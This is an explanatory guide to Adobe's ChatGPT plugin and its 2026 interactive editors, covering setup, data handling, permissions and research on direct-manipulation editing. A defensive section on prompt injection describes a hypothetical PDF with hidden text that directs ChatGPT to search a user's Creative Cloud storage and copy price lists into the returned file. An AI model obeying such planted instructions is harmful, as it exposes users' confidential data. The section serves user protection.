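# Adobe's image, design and PDF editors inside ChatGPT

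## What Adobe added to ChatGPT in September 2026

The Adobe plugin lets people edit images, designs and PDFs with Adobe's software inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant. On 29 September 2026, Adobe added three interactive editors to the plugin, one each for images, designs and PDFs, which open beside the conversation. Users can brush over part of a picture, move a slider or retype a line of a document by hand, then go back to typing requests. The editor passes information about the work back to ChatGPT. Adobe timed the release for DevDay, OpenAI's conference for software developers.

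ChatGPT is the host, the chat product in which another company's software appears, and Adobe is the partner that supplies the software. Most of the features come from three Adobe products. Photoshop edits photographs and other images. Adobe Express makes designs such as invitations and social media posts, usually from a template. Acrobat creates, edits and combines PDFs. When Adobe (2025) first brought the three into ChatGPT, it said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and that it wanted to reach people who might be new to its products.

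### Plugins, tool calls and the side panel

A plugin is an installable package that gives ChatGPT another service's tools and, optionally, an interface for them. According to OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin can include skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task; connected apps, which link an outside account and the actions it allows; templates for workplace administrators; and extensions, which let the user open files or fill in forms on the screen. A plugin without an interface does all its work in the background.

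That hidden work consists of tool calls. A tool is one operation that the partner's software offers to the language model, such as blurring a background, and a tool call is the model's request to run it. Suppose a user uploads a portrait and types "blur the background". OpenAI's model compares the request with the descriptions of its tools, picks one, and sends a message that names the tool and gives the details, including which picture to change. Adobe's software edits the picture and returns the result, which ChatGPT shows in the conversation.

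This division makes the results less predictable. Fast Company Middle East's *Adobe’s new plug-in turns ChatGPT into a Canva rival* quotes Forest Key, an Adobe vice president, who called them "non-deterministic", meaning that the same request can produce different edits. Key said that ChatGPT chooses how to use Adobe's tools and sometimes combines them in ways nobody scripted. Its memory of a user's earlier conversations can also affect how it interprets a request. Key meant "non-deterministic" partly as praise, but someone who wants to make a picture slightly brighter may prefer a slider.

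ChatGPT and Adobe exchange messages through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI assistant call tools and read data from another service. Anthropic, which makes the rival assistant Claude, created it. Adobe builds all its connectors for chat assistants on MCP, which makes it easier to offer similar tools in several assistants. Buttons and sliders are harder to offer across assistants than tools are. In a July 2026 FAQ, Adobe said its connectors were designed for prompts and batch work, and that richer interfaces depended on the assistant's support for them. Adobe therefore could not display an editor in an assistant until that assistant supported it.

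Adobe's interactive editors now open in ChatGPT's side panel, the area beside the conversation. Adobe's earlier controls sat in a widget, a small interactive box within the chat that the user could enlarge to fill the screen.

### From three apps to one plugin

OpenAI laid the groundwork on 6 October 2025, when it opened ChatGPT to other companies' apps. Its announcement, *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025), describes apps that respond to ordinary language and include interactive interfaces in the chat. According to The Decoder's *Developers can now build and deploy both apps and agents*, the software kit for building these apps extended MCP to support web-style pages, login and payment.

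Adobe launched separate apps for Photoshop, Express and Acrobat on this base on 10 December 2025, free to ChatGPT users. Users typed an app's name and an instruction, such as "Adobe Photoshop, help me blur the background of this image." With Express, people could browse templates, fill in text, swap pictures and animate the result. Acrobat could edit, merge and compress PDFs, pull out text or tables, and redact sensitive details.

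The first Photoshop app for ChatGPT had limited editing features. *Edit and finetune images with Adobe Photoshop for ChatGPT* (Srishti_Bali, 2025), a staff post on Adobe's community site, described changes to background, light and color, plus effects such as motion blur and duotone. Users could combine edits with further prompts. They had to move to Photoshop on the web or on a phone to crop, retouch, add text, remove objects, or work with layers and masks. *Agentic photo editing is here*, an article in Digital Camera World, quoted an Adobe spokesperson as saying that these were "standard Photoshop edits and not generative edits". They were adjustment edits, which change the values of existing pixels by a set amount. In a generative edit, a model creates new pixels, for example to fill in the table behind a removed object.

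Generative edits followed in March 2026, according to Adobe's release notes for Photoshop on the web. From then on, users could add or remove objects and change backgrounds by typing a request, as Adobe's *Edit and transform images with Photoshop for ChatGPT* explains. By September, users had therefore been able to remove objects from photographs inside ChatGPT for half a year.

The change of name from "app" to "plugin" was OpenAI's. On 9 July 2026 it turned its app directory into a plugin directory, according to Scrimba's *How to Install and Use a ChatGPT Plugin*. Apps are still the connections to outside services, but plugins now contain them. Accounts of Adobe in ChatGPT therefore call much the same thing an "app" before that summer and a "plugin" after it.

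On 6 August 2026 Adobe combined its three ChatGPT apps into one plugin. Adobe (2026) counted more than 70 tools in it, drawn from Photoshop, Express and Acrobat as well as the image generator Firefly, the video editor Premiere and several other products. Users now typed "@Adobe" and described the result they wanted, without having to know which product would produce it. Adobe's examples were mostly large jobs, such as giving a whole set of campaign photographs one look, cutting a long video into a highlight reel, or turning a spreadsheet into event badges. The company still sent people to its full applications for "pixel-level precision". RedShark News' *Adobe folds Photoshop, Express, Acrobat, and more into single ChatGPT plugin* reported that the plugin replaced the old apps. Adobe told existing users of the Photoshop version to reconnect.

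The interactive editors arrived less than eight weeks later. Adobe's *Explore all imaging topics*, an index of the company's posts, dates the announcement to 29 September and describes it as "new hands-on editing controls for images, designs, and PDFs". Five days earlier, Adobe had announced a version of its tools for Google's Gemini and new ways to edit PDFs and Express designs in Claude.

### What each editor does

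The image editor runs on Photoshop. The user opens a picture in the side panel and marks part of it by selecting an object or brushing over an area. The user then asks ChatGPT to have the plugin make a change, and fine-tunes the result with sliders for hue, saturation, contrast and other values. Stout's *Adobe ChatGPT plugin gets interactive editing*, which quotes the announcement by Adobe's Deepti Pradeep, adds that the sliders depend on the request. A user who asks for an object in a different color gets scoped color controls, meaning sliders that affect only the selected part of the image. Pradeep's example combines a generative edit and an adjustment edit in one short session, using a photograph of a latte with a stray napkin beside it.

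The design editor runs on Adobe Express. Stout describes the same sequence of selecting, asking and fine-tuning for the design and image editors, but his one example from Adobe is a photograph. The announcement is less clear about how the sequence works on a flyer, where the parts are text boxes and pictures laid over a background.

The PDF editor uses Acrobat's tools. A document opens in the side panel, where the user can revise its text or highlight passages, then send that context back to ChatGPT to continue the task. In one of Adobe's examples, a freelancer highlights a paragraph in a contract and asks for related passages.

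All three depend on shared context, which is the information about the file, the selection and the edits that passes between the conversation and the editor. Stout reports that edits stay in context when the user moves between them, so the user does not need to upload the file or explain the work again.

### New features and older ones

The brushes were new, but sliders had been in the Photoshop app since its first version. Adobe mentioned sliders for brightness and contrast in its release of 10 December 2025, and Srishti_Bali explained the same day that users could reach them by clicking a thumbnail to open the full-screen view. Some coverage wrongly presented sliders as new. gen-ai.news' *Adobe Announces More Interactive Editing Controls Are Coming for its Plugin* (2026) called "dynamic sliders for hue, saturation, and contrast" part of the core change, and the headline of Stout's report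 described Adobe as putting "brushes and sliders" inside ChatGPT's image editing. RedShark News, which published Stout's report, had itself covered sliders in the December version.

Controls that change with the request were also not new. Tech Edition (2025) reported that the December Photoshop app showed the most relevant controls for each task.

The PDF editor has an even closer predecessor in the Acrobat app, which already let users retype a line of a PDF without leaving ChatGPT in the winter of 2025–26. In Adobe's December 2025 help page, *Edit and organize PDFs in ChatGPT*, the preview of a finished file has buttons for editing text, adding highlights and adding comments. In one example on an Adobe page from January 2026, a job applicant merges a résumé, cover letter and references by prompt, then changes a company's name in the letter by hand.

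The clearest addition is selecting by hand. Adobe had promised in December that users could "adjust a specific part of an image", but it mentions no brush or other selection tool in its instructions for the app, which leaves users to identify the part in the prompt. That works well enough for "the background" but badly for the second cup from the left or one patch of a plain wall. The brush lets users select such areas by direct manipulation, which means acting on an object instead of describing the change.

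Adobe made the link back to the conversation a selling point in September, but its origin is harder to date. The October 2025 kit already let an app pass context to the model, so the channel existed before Adobe had any product in ChatGPT. In one of the January examples, a user merges several proposals, reorders the pages by hand, then types a request to compress the file. The request makes sense only if it applies to the reordered file, a hint that Adobe's apps kept some continuity. But a file can carry over without the model being told what the user changed, and Adobe's instructions for the early apps do not mention any such report to the model.

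| | Three apps, 10 December 2025 | One plugin, 6 August 2026 | Interactive editors, 29 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual selection in an image | None described; the user names the part in a prompt | None described | Yes, by brush or by picking an object |
| Sliders | Yes, in Photoshop's full-screen view | Small controls after an edit, type not specified | Yes, scoped to the selection |
| Manual editing of PDF text | Yes, in the Acrobat widget | Not described | Yes, in the side panel |
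| Edits reported back to the chat | Possible in the host; not described by Adobe | Not described | Yes |

The August column is the least certain. The single plugin had some interface from the start, since Key spoke that month of "little controls that appear" once a user wants finer adjustments, and Adobe's announcement mentioned interactive previews of design templates. It is unclear whether users could also edit PDFs by hand. Adobe's Acrobat instructions, as revised on 5 August, one day before the launch, still had users select "Edit" and change the document in the widget, but they covered the separate Acrobat app. Adobe's guide to the new plugin, last updated on 11 September, describes work by prompt throughout. Some manual controls may have been dropped in the merger and returned in September in a better form, or they may have been there all along and Adobe simply stopped writing about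 them.

### Where the editors are available

Stout reported that by 1 October Adobe was rolling the editors out globally on ChatGPT's website and in its app. It is not obvious which app this meant. Adobe had used the same phrase, "web and app", for the plugin in August, and reporters interpreted it differently. Oberoi (2026), in *Stop jumping between Adobe apps with this new ChatGPT plugin*, took it to mean only the website and the desktop app, while Fast Company Middle East included phones.

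Adobe's instructions support the narrower reading. The guide of 11 September lists ChatGPT on the web and, on the desktop, the Work and Codex modes that OpenAI offers alongside ordinary chat. *Go from idea to finished in one conversation*, the plugin's product page, likewise tells people to install it from ChatGPT "on web or desktop". The December apps, by contrast, ran on the iPhone from the first day, and Express also ran on Android.

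Availability appears unchanged since the launch. Adobe's index of imaging posts runs to 17 November 2026, after its annual MAX conference, and lists no other posts about the ChatGPT plugin since the launch. The editors should be available in a browser and in the desktop app. They may not be available on a phone, so it is worth checking before planning work that depends on them.

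## Installing the plugin and deciding what it may see

Installing the plugin takes a few clicks in a browser or in ChatGPT's desktop app, and nobody needs an Adobe account to begin. Adobe gives the steps in its guide of 11 September, and the Adobe product page adds the category to look in:

1. Open ChatGPT and select Plugins in the left sidebar.
2. Search for "Adobe", or look under Creativity, and select Install plugin.
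3. On the sign-in screen, log in to an Adobe account or continue as a guest.
4. Select Try in chat, or start a new chat from the sidebar.
5. Type @Adobe, choose Adobe from the menu, attach the file and describe the change.

A search may turn up more than one Adobe product. In August, Android Authority said the right listing reads "Adobe Design, combine, and edit". OpenAI's directory page for the plugin shows a separate Adobe Express plugin as a related plugin. Adobe suggests that users who are unsure where to start ask "What tools are available in Adobe?"

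ChatGPT can also use the plugin when the user hasn't typed @Adobe. OpenAI says ChatGPT automatically uses installed plugins when they are relevant to a request. Someone who installs this one for holiday pictures could later ask for help with a work PDF without mentioning Adobe, and ChatGPT could still send the file there. The approval settings described below are the main check on this.

The steps differ slightly in Codex, where the user opens Sources in a task, selects Use plugins and picks Adobe from the list. OpenAI's plugin directory also opens on phones, but the editors may not work there, since a plugin's tools and interactive views can vary by device. Adobe tells users of its similar Claude connector to set up on a computer and then run the same workflows from a phone, but its ChatGPT guide does not include this advice.

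The plugin works only in English. Adobe recommends version 143 or later of Chrome or Edge, or Safari 26 or later on a Mac. It also lists macOS 18.2 as a minimum, which must be a mistake, since Apple skipped from macOS 15 to macOS 26.

### What guests, free accounts and paid plans get

A guest can start work immediately. Signing in with a free Adobe account adds more skills, generative tools, file storage and continuity between sessions. A guest can probably brighten a photograph, but will have to sign in to remove a stray napkin from it, because that requires a generative edit.

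Adobe's guide does not list which tools are available at each level. The closest thing to a list is for the Claude connector, where guests get about 40 standard tools and account holders get more tools and higher usage limits, according to Adobe's *Getting started*. The tools that need a sign-in include the video tools and generative expand, which extends a picture past its edges, according to Adobe's *FAQ & support* for the same connector. The ChatGPT plugin has more tools, so its numbers will be different.

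It is less clear what a paid plan adds. Tom's Guide's *Adobe just supercharged ChatGPT’s creative powers* says the plugin's full range requires a Creative Cloud subscription. Adobe's connectors FAQ is vaguer, saying that some capabilities "may require an eligible Adobe subscription", and for Claude Adobe puts the number at "a few tools". Starting with a free account therefore seems sensible. If a feature needs a paid plan, the user will have to buy the plan on Adobe's own site. OpenAI's developer guidelines, *Plugins*, let a plugin explain that a feature needs a different plan but forbid it to display subscription plans, promote upgrades or link to a checkout.

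Adobe uses credits to meter its generative features. According to Adobe's *Generative credits FAQ*, paid subscribers' credits renew each month on the billing date, while free users receive theirs when they first use a generative feature. Some plans, including Creative Cloud Pro, allow unlimited standard generations and use credits only for premium ones. Adobe's plugin guide does not mention credits, so users may want to check their balance before and after their first generative edit in ChatGPT. The same edit may also count toward the limits of their ChatGPT plan, since app use can count toward both companies' limits, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*.

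Adobe's guide also gives no usage limits, file types or file sizes. Gizbot reported that the old separate Photoshop app took JPEG and PNG images up to 20 MB and the Acrobat app took files up to 100 MB, but those apps are gone and their limits may no longer apply. ChatGPT's own upload limits still do. OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT* lists them as 20 MB for an image and 512 MB for any other file, with lower caps for spreadsheets and very long documents. A JPEG from a phone will nearly always be small enough, but a studio photographer's TIFF is often too large. Adobe advises Claude users with this problem to convert the file to a high-quality JPEG.

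### What happens to one uploaded file

When someone on a personal ChatGPT plan who has signed in to Adobe uploads a photograph and asks for warmer colors, ChatGPT stores the photograph in both the conversation and the Library before Adobe is involved. The Library is a file store where ChatGPT automatically saves what people upload and create.

ChatGPT then sends Adobe what it needs for the edit, possibly along with information about the user. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* lists relevant parts of the conversation, the user's IP address, device or browser details, language, time zone, and approximate location, possibly as specific as a postal code. If ChatGPT's Memory feature is on, it may also send relevant memories. In OpenAI's example, a user of another design app, Canva, asks for a flyer "for my business", and ChatGPT can share with Canva a memory that the business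 is dog-walking.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, each tool should request only the minimum it needs for its task, and a plugin must not request or reconstruct the full chat log. OpenAI can remove plugins that break these rules. But ChatGPT still selects which parts of a conversation are relevant, and a user cannot easily predict what it will send. Starting a new chat for each sensitive file is a simple precaution because it leaves little else to send.

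Adobe edits the photograph and returns the result to the chat. A signed-in user may also find a copy in Creative Cloud, Adobe's online storage. Adobe promises signed-in users storage for their files but does not say in its guide whether it saves every result there automatically. Its troubleshooting advice for Claude suggests that it normally does, because Adobe tells users whose final file didn't save to check that they are signed in and have space left.

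| Copy | How long it lasts | May the company train on it? | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversation | Until the user deletes it, then normally up to 30 days | On personal plans, if the training setting is on | Delete the chat |
| ChatGPT Library | Until the user deletes it, then normally up to 30 days | Same as the conversation | Delete the file in the Library as well |
| Adobe's copy for processing | No period in Adobe's plugin guide | No rule in Adobe's plugin guide | No instructions in Adobe's plugin guide |
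| Creative Cloud | No period in Adobe's plugin guide | No rule in Adobe's plugin guide | Delete it in Creative Cloud |

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* allows storage beyond 30 days for security or legal reasons, and the 30-day limit does not cover chats that OpenAI has already separated from the user's identity. People are most likely to forget the Library copy, because deleting the chat does not remove it. ChatGPT does not save uploads from a temporary chat to the Library, though OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days. Adobe's guide does not mention temporary chats, so it is safer to try the plugin in one with an unimportant file first.

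The training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is under Data Controls in ChatGPT's settings. When it is on, OpenAI may train on uploaded files and information from apps on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI does not train on this data by default on Business, Enterprise and Edu plans. The setting does not affect Adobe, which handles the data it receives under its own terms.

For those terms, users must consult Adobe's privacy policy. OpenAI requires every plugin developer to publish a policy covering what data is collected, why, who receives it and how long it is kept, and users can read it before installing the plugin. The requirement doesn't name AI training, although training would be a purpose. Adobe's help pages for its ChatGPT products don't provide these details. The security and privacy section in the overview of the older Acrobat app contains only general assurances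 that Adobe values privacy and follows regulations.

The guidelines also exclude some files that people might want to edit, because plugins may not collect or process payment card data, passwords, protected health information, or government identifiers such as social security numbers. But in January, Adobe suggested using the Acrobat app for an apartment application with a scan of the applicant's ID, and for redacting personal details from a medical report. It is hard to see how a plugin could handle the ID scan within OpenAI's current rules. Users would do better to keep such documents out of ChatGPT.

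### Approvals, workplace controls and disconnecting

Users meet two separate requests for permission. When they sign in to a partner's account, the partner's screen lists the services and access that ChatGPT wants, as OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* describes. This decides what ChatGPT can reach. ChatGPT's own settings decide when it has to ask before using that access, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels:

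- **Always ask** requires approval for reading and for changes.
- **Allow read actions** requires approval only for changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions** lets ChatGPT go ahead unless it judges an action to be riskier.
- **Allow all actions** removes the prompts, and OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk.

The low-risk approval level applies unless the user or an administrator has chosen another. OpenAI says that creating or editing a file may need extra review, and it tells developers to label any tool that uploads files elsewhere as one that makes changes. Read strictly, this guidance covers every edit of an uploaded picture. But the label doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will ask for approval at the low-risk level, so anyone who wants to see each request before a file leaves ChatGPT can choose Always ask under Settings, Plugins, Permissions. Some controls appear only for a connected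 account, so a guest may not see them all.

A workplace administrator can overrule most of this. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators can disable the Adobe plugin or the app inside it. For some apps, they can also switch off individual read and write actions or restrict which email domains people sign in with. Enterprise and Edu administrators can also limit access by role. Apps are on by default in Business workspaces, while new apps are generally off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces. In some Enterprise and Edu workspaces, authorized administrators can also see records of what ChatGPT sent to an app and what the app returned.

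Enterprise customers can ask OpenAI to stop staff from connecting company accounts to their personal ChatGPT, but only for a fixed list of apps. The list includes Figma, Dropbox and Box but not Adobe. Even if an employer blocks the plugin in its own workspace, an employee could still connect the company's Adobe account to a personal ChatGPT account.

Users can disconnect Adobe by opening Settings, selecting Plugins and then Adobe, and choosing Disconnect from the three-dot menu. Uninstalling the plugin can also disconnect its accounts. Disconnecting only prevents future access. OpenAI notes that information from an app stays in any conversation that used it until the user deletes the conversation. Library files, ChatGPT's memories and anything in Creative Cloud need deleting separately.

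### When a document contains instructions

A language model receives the user's request and the contents of an attached document as text, and it can't always distinguish instructions from other content. If the document contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it, which is called prompt injection. This can happen by accident, but the usual worry is that an attacker will hide the sentence, for example in white letters on a white page.

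Plugins can make malicious instructions more harmful because the model can act on what it reads. The Adobe plugin can search a signed-in user's Creative Cloud files. An attacker might put instructions in a PDF for ChatGPT to find the user's price lists and copy their contents into the document the user is about to send back. This example is hypothetical, not a reported attack on Adobe's plugin, but it uses the tools only for their intended functions.

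OpenAI says it uses testing, monitoring, access controls and several layers of safeguards against prompt injection, but that these do not eliminate the risk. It advises administrators to review each app's access and enabled actions. ChatGPT may refuse a sensitive action instead of asking the user to approve it.

Users have the best chance of catching an injected instruction when they read the approval card, which describes the app and the proposed action. Someone who asked for a highlighted paragraph should decline a search of their cloud storage. The default setting approves low-risk actions without a card, so it makes sense to switch to "Always ask" before opening a document from a stranger. Working as a guest also helps because there is no Adobe storage to search. Neither step protects against an instruction that only changes the text of the result, so users still have to read the finished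 file.

### A holiday photo, a product shot and a contract

The holiday photo is fine to upload. A guest session should be enough to brighten it, and a free account will probably be enough to remove a passer-by. Parents who don't want pictures of their children used to train OpenAI's models can turn off the training setting before uploading, then delete the photo from both the chat and the Library afterward.

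A personal ChatGPT plan is a poor choice for the unreleased product shot, because the designer's employer has no control over the copies and OpenAI may train on them if the training setting is on. A company workspace is better if the administrator has enabled the plugin and somebody has read Adobe's terms on retention and training. The designer should then sign in with the company's Adobe account, so that any saved copy goes to company storage. Adobe receives the picture even in guest mode. If nobody has checked the terms, the shot should stay in Photoshop on the designer's computer until the launch.

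The client contract should stay out of ChatGPT unless the client has agreed to let both OpenAI and Adobe receive it, because confidentiality clauses often forbid disclosure to outside companies. Contracts may also contain bank details or identity numbers. These have to be redacted in desktop Acrobat before the upload, because by the time the plugin can redact them, the full document is already in the chat and the Library. If the client does agree, the safest arrangement is a new chat in a company workspace, with approvals set to Always ask and no Creative Cloud account connected. The other side may have drafted the contract, so its text should be treated with the same caution as any outside document.

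## Choosing between a prompt, the side panel and a full Adobe application

Someone with a picture open in ChatGPT can type a request for the next change, make it by hand in the side panel, or take the file to a full application such as Photoshop. They can choose again at every edit, and many jobs use more than one of these options. A prompt suits a goal that is easy to name, such as "blur the background", or a change that applies to many files. The side panel suits edits where the hard part is showing where the change goes or how strong it should be. The full application suits commercial printing, fine masks (which control exactly which pixels an edit touches) and work in layers (which keep the parts of a picture on separate sheets).

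Prompts have the biggest advantage over manual editing in repeated work. One example on Adobe's product page is a prompt to make a PDF flyer for every property in a list of real estate data. But one misunderstood request can spoil the whole batch. To reduce this risk, the plugin's batch photo editing skill finishes the first picture and shows it for approval before editing the rest, according to techtiff in *ChatGPT Just Put Adobe to Work*.

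### Why "slightly warmer, only the cup" is hard to say

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" and set out the idea in *Direct Manipulation: A Step Beyond Programming Languages* (1983). At the time, operating a computer usually meant typing commands in a syntax that people had to memorize. Shneiderman looked at the programs that users were enthusiastic about and asked what they had in common. Masson, Malacria and colleagues (2023), in *DirectGPT*, list his three principles:

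- The object stays visible while the user works on it.
- The user acts on it physically or presses labeled buttons, with no complex syntax to write.
- Each action is quick, small and reversible, and its effect shows immediately.

One of Shneiderman's examples was driving. A driver turns the wheel, sees the car change direction and corrects the turn. It would be much harder to steer by typing "left 30 degrees" and then asking where the car had ended up.

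Edwin Hutchins, James Hollan and Donald Norman explained the difference in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (1985). They described a "gulf of execution" between what a person wants and the actions a system accepts, and a "gulf of evaluation" between what the system displays and what the person needs to know to judge the result. Crossing either gulf takes mental effort, and a direct interface narrows both.

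Suppose an image shows three cups on a table and the user wants the left one slightly warmer in color. The user doesn't know what number "slightly" stands for, so ChatGPT has to choose one when it calls Adobe's tool. The user also has to describe the cup by its position, which leaves open whether the saucer counts. If the cup comes back too orange, asking for "a bit less" leaves ChatGPT to choose a number again. By hand, the user can brush over the cup and move a slider until the color looks right, without needing to know the number.

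Masson and colleagues point out that ordinary software splits a command into a noun and a verb. The user points at an object (the noun) and chooses an action (the verb), whereas a chat box needs both in one sentence. Adobe's side panel separates them again, because the user can mark the object with a brush and describe the edit in a prompt. "Put-That-There", a system from around 1980, already combined pointing with spoken commands.

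Words are still a reasonable place to start. Amin, Dutoit and colleagues (2026), in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing*, interviewed eight people who edit images and found that they often began with a feeling or a goal. A visual designer said he starts with something like "make this warmer" and then goes back and forth between that goal and settings such as brightness, curves and color balance. Writing a prompt and then adjusting a slider fits this way of working fairly well.

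### What happens when people try both

Masson and colleagues measured the difference between ordinary chat and DirectGPT, a layer they added to ChatGPT that let people select a word, a piece of code or a shape and type a short instruction that applied only to the selection. The study is dated, since DirectGPT ran on GPT-3.5. Twelve people, all with experience of programming and of ChatGPT, each did 12 tasks with DirectGPT and 12 with a copy of the ordinary chat. They edited passages from novels, short JavaScript functions and simple drawings, with a limit of three minutes per task.

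| Average per task | DirectGPT | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 56 seconds | 1 minute 57 seconds |
| Number of prompts | 1.90 | 3.67 |
| Words per prompt | 5.83 | 19.98 |
| Closeness to the target, rated by the user from 1 to 5 | 4.84 | 3.89 |
| Share of tasks that hit the time limit | 8% | 35% |

Part of the time difference came from waiting, because the chat often had to write out a whole passage to change a few words. Excluding waiting time, DirectGPT was still 46 seconds faster.

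Selecting helped more when the part to be edited was harder to describe. It saved 78 seconds per task on prose, 34 on drawings and 27 on code, though on code it brought the results no closer to the intended ones. Participants said that code is easy to refer to, since a phrase like "the first inner for loop" identifies one thing. In prose, they had to refer to paragraphs, sentences and occurrences of words. Objects in a photograph of a crowded table are probably also hard to describe, though the drawings in the study were only a few circles and lines.

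Every participant used prompts alone for tasks that changed the whole object, such as putting a story into the future tense or turning a drawing upside down. Selecting a part doesn't help when the change applies everywhere. But three quarters of the tasks were local edits, so the averages may make selecting look more useful than it is in everyday work.

A newer experiment comes closer to what Adobe now offers. Amin and colleagues built Atelier, an image editor in which a language model chooses the controls. When a user asked it to "make the leaves pop", it produced two sliders, one for leaf contrast and one for crisp detail. Moving the first from 100 to 128 raised contrast from 20 to 49, raised whites from 8 to 41 and lowered blacks from -12 to -44. The user could open the slider and change each of these ordinary settings separately. Adobe's scoped controls also depend on the request, as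 Stout reported, but Adobe may choose them differently.

Twelve people tried Atelier: six professionals and six self-described intermediate users. Each edited one photograph with the AI-chosen sliders and another without them. Both versions had the usual manual controls, object selection and generative fill, so the study compared two kinds of hands-on editing and did not compare typed prompts with sliders.

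Eleven of the 12 people preferred the version with AI-chosen sliders, and the other rated the two equally. It took about as long as the other version, 16.6 minutes against 16.8. People made more manual adjustments with it, about 26 per minute against 11. On average they accepted only about a third of the AI's proposals unchanged, so they seem to have used the sliders as a starting point.

Six of the 12 participants also felt more in control when they chose the settings themselves, while three felt more in control with the AI's choices. Separate ratings of control showed the same pattern, but the difference was barely statistically significant. With so few people and many measures, this is weak evidence at most. Samples of this size are common in the field. *DirectGPT* had 12 participants, as did the qualitative study in *AI-Instruments* (2025), which compared on-screen tools with chat prompting.

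In the interviews, one participant liked not having to "search through 400 sliders", but she found that some effects were too weak even with the sliders all the way up. Another asked for a green boat and couldn't get one, though the AI had identified the right object. A user who has either problem in ChatGPT can try one more prompt and then move to Photoshop, which has the full set of controls.

### Changes outside the selected area

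Generative edits can alter parts of the picture that nobody asked to change, and these changes are easy to miss. *FlashEdit* (2025) reports that many editing methods visibly change the area outside a mask even when the mask is precise. The models it discusses relate every part of an image to every other part, so the instruction for the selected area can affect the rest. Researchers have started to score this fault separately. In *GEditBench v2* (2026), a judge compares two edited versions with the original, ignores the area that was supposed to change, and picks the version that better preserved everything else.

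Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VibeEdit*, measured how much the rest of a picture changes during an edit. In their editor, the user circles an object, scribbles over it or draws an arrow, and can write a short note beside the mark, such as a new color. Their 419-case benchmark emphasizes scenes with several similar objects. VibeEdit received the marks and notes, while competing editors received careful written instructions averaging 21 words.

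The measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB), of the area outside the edit:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ mean squared error)

Here 255 is the highest value a pixel can have in an ordinary image, and the error is the difference between the original and edited pixels. A higher score means less unwanted change. VibeEdit scored 32.8 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of about 6 steps out of 255. FireRed, the text-instructed editor with the best overall marks for quality, scored 24.0 dB, or about 16 steps. VibeEdit also scored higher, 79.9% against 67.4%, on a checklist that covered whether the edit succeeded, how good it looked and whether the rest of the image was preserved.

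VibeEdit's training, and not just the marks, explains part of this result. The six other editors that Zhao and colleagues tested both ways all scored higher on the checklist with text. FireRed scored 67.4% with a written instruction but 22.8% with a marked-up picture, and some editors left the marks in the finished image. VibeEdit was trained to read marks, then went through a further round that rewarded it for leaving the surroundings alone. Before that last round, it scored 67.8% on the checklist, about level with FireRed's text score, and 27.0 dB outside the edit. How much a brush helps therefore depends on how well the software can use the selection.

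None of these experiments or benchmarks tested Adobe's plugin. They support the general advice to point at things that are hard to describe, but they don't measure how well Adobe's brush confines a generative edit to the selected area. Adjustment edits should be safer, because software can leave every pixel outside the selection unchanged. After a generative edit, the whole picture is worth comparing with the original.

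### What designers object to

In Engadget's *Adobe's new ChatGPT plugin brings 70 of its tools to OpenAI's chatbot* (2026), Adobe's Forest Key says that the company's flagship apps go deeper when a project needs precise manual work, and that the plugin "isn't a replacement" for them.

In an August Creative Bloq article, *You can now plug Adobe straight into ChatGPT*, Tom May asked why people who already pay for those apps would use the plugin. Subscribers already have layers, masks, detailed color work and an undo history in familiar menus, he wrote, and would be giving these up to type a sentence and hope that the plugin picks the right tool. He guessed that in most cases it would be more trouble than it was worth.

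The interactive editors, which came out about six weeks later, restore some of the manual control May missed, but not the layers. He still saw a use for the plugin "at the edges of a job", such as cutting short clips from a two-hour video or putting together a mood board during a client call. That seems about right for professionals, but people who have never learned Photoshop's menus give up much less by typing.

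Other doubts concern AI editing in general. Before building Atelier, Amin and colleagues interviewed eight people, including a user experience designer who called AI "a hit or miss" and said it left him without control of the final result. RedShark News also expected Adobe's users to need some course correction when the chat "takes an idea and runs with it". The designer saved intermediate steps so that he could go back when an edit failed and generate it again. In ChatGPT, saving a step means downloading a copy before any edit that would be hard to repeat. An architect in the same group used AI only for quick edits and manual tools for the final presentation.

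The visual designer who starts from "make this warmer" complained instead that a result is harder to trust or refine when he can't see how an effect works on the picture. A slider marked "contrast" partly helps, because he can at least tell what it changes, whereas a generative edit gives him only the finished pixels. When someone else may need to check or revise the work, that is a good reason to use Photoshop, where an adjustment layer keeps its settings visible.

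AI suggestions may also influence the editor's choices about how a picture should look. One participant in the Atelier trial said that even a brief glimpse of the AI's version primes the person editing, and he wanted to be able to turn the suggestions off. When asked which final image felt more like their own work, seven of the 12 participants saw no difference, four chose the version without AI-chosen sliders and one chose the version with them. Designers who are bothered by this influence can settle the look of a picture by hand first and leave the repetitive work to the plugin.

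### What survives a handoff

Adobe says that people can continue in its applications "right where you left off". In its example, a user edits a set of product photographs in ChatGPT, then opens the best one in Photoshop to combine it with other images and refine it with layers and masks. The picture carries over to Photoshop, but Adobe doesn't promise that the earlier edits arrive as separate layers. In its example, layers appear only after the user opens the picture in Photoshop.

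Separate layers make it easier to change an edit later. Suppose the plugin has removed a napkin from a table and brightened a cup. If each edit is on its own layer, the user can reduce the brightness without bringing back the napkin. With a flat image, the user can only darken the cup again, which won't restore any highlight detail lost in the brightening.

A PSD, Photoshop's own format, can hold Photoshop layers, unlike a JPEG or PNG. The Layers panel confirms whether a picture has separate layers, because a flat picture appears there as a single layer.

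The edit history is even less likely to transfer. Photoshop clears its History panel when a document closes, so even a file edited only in Photoshop loses its undo steps. The ChatGPT conversation keeps a record of the requests, but Photoshop can't step backward through them. A brush selection will probably be lost too, unless the plugin has saved it in the file as a mask.

PDFs should remain easier to edit than photographs because the format stores text, highlights and comments as separate items, which Acrobat should be able to open and change. Key told Fast Company Middle East that users can continue working on designs in Express. The text in a flyer will stay easy to edit if the flyer opens there as an Express design, but not if the user has exported it as a picture.

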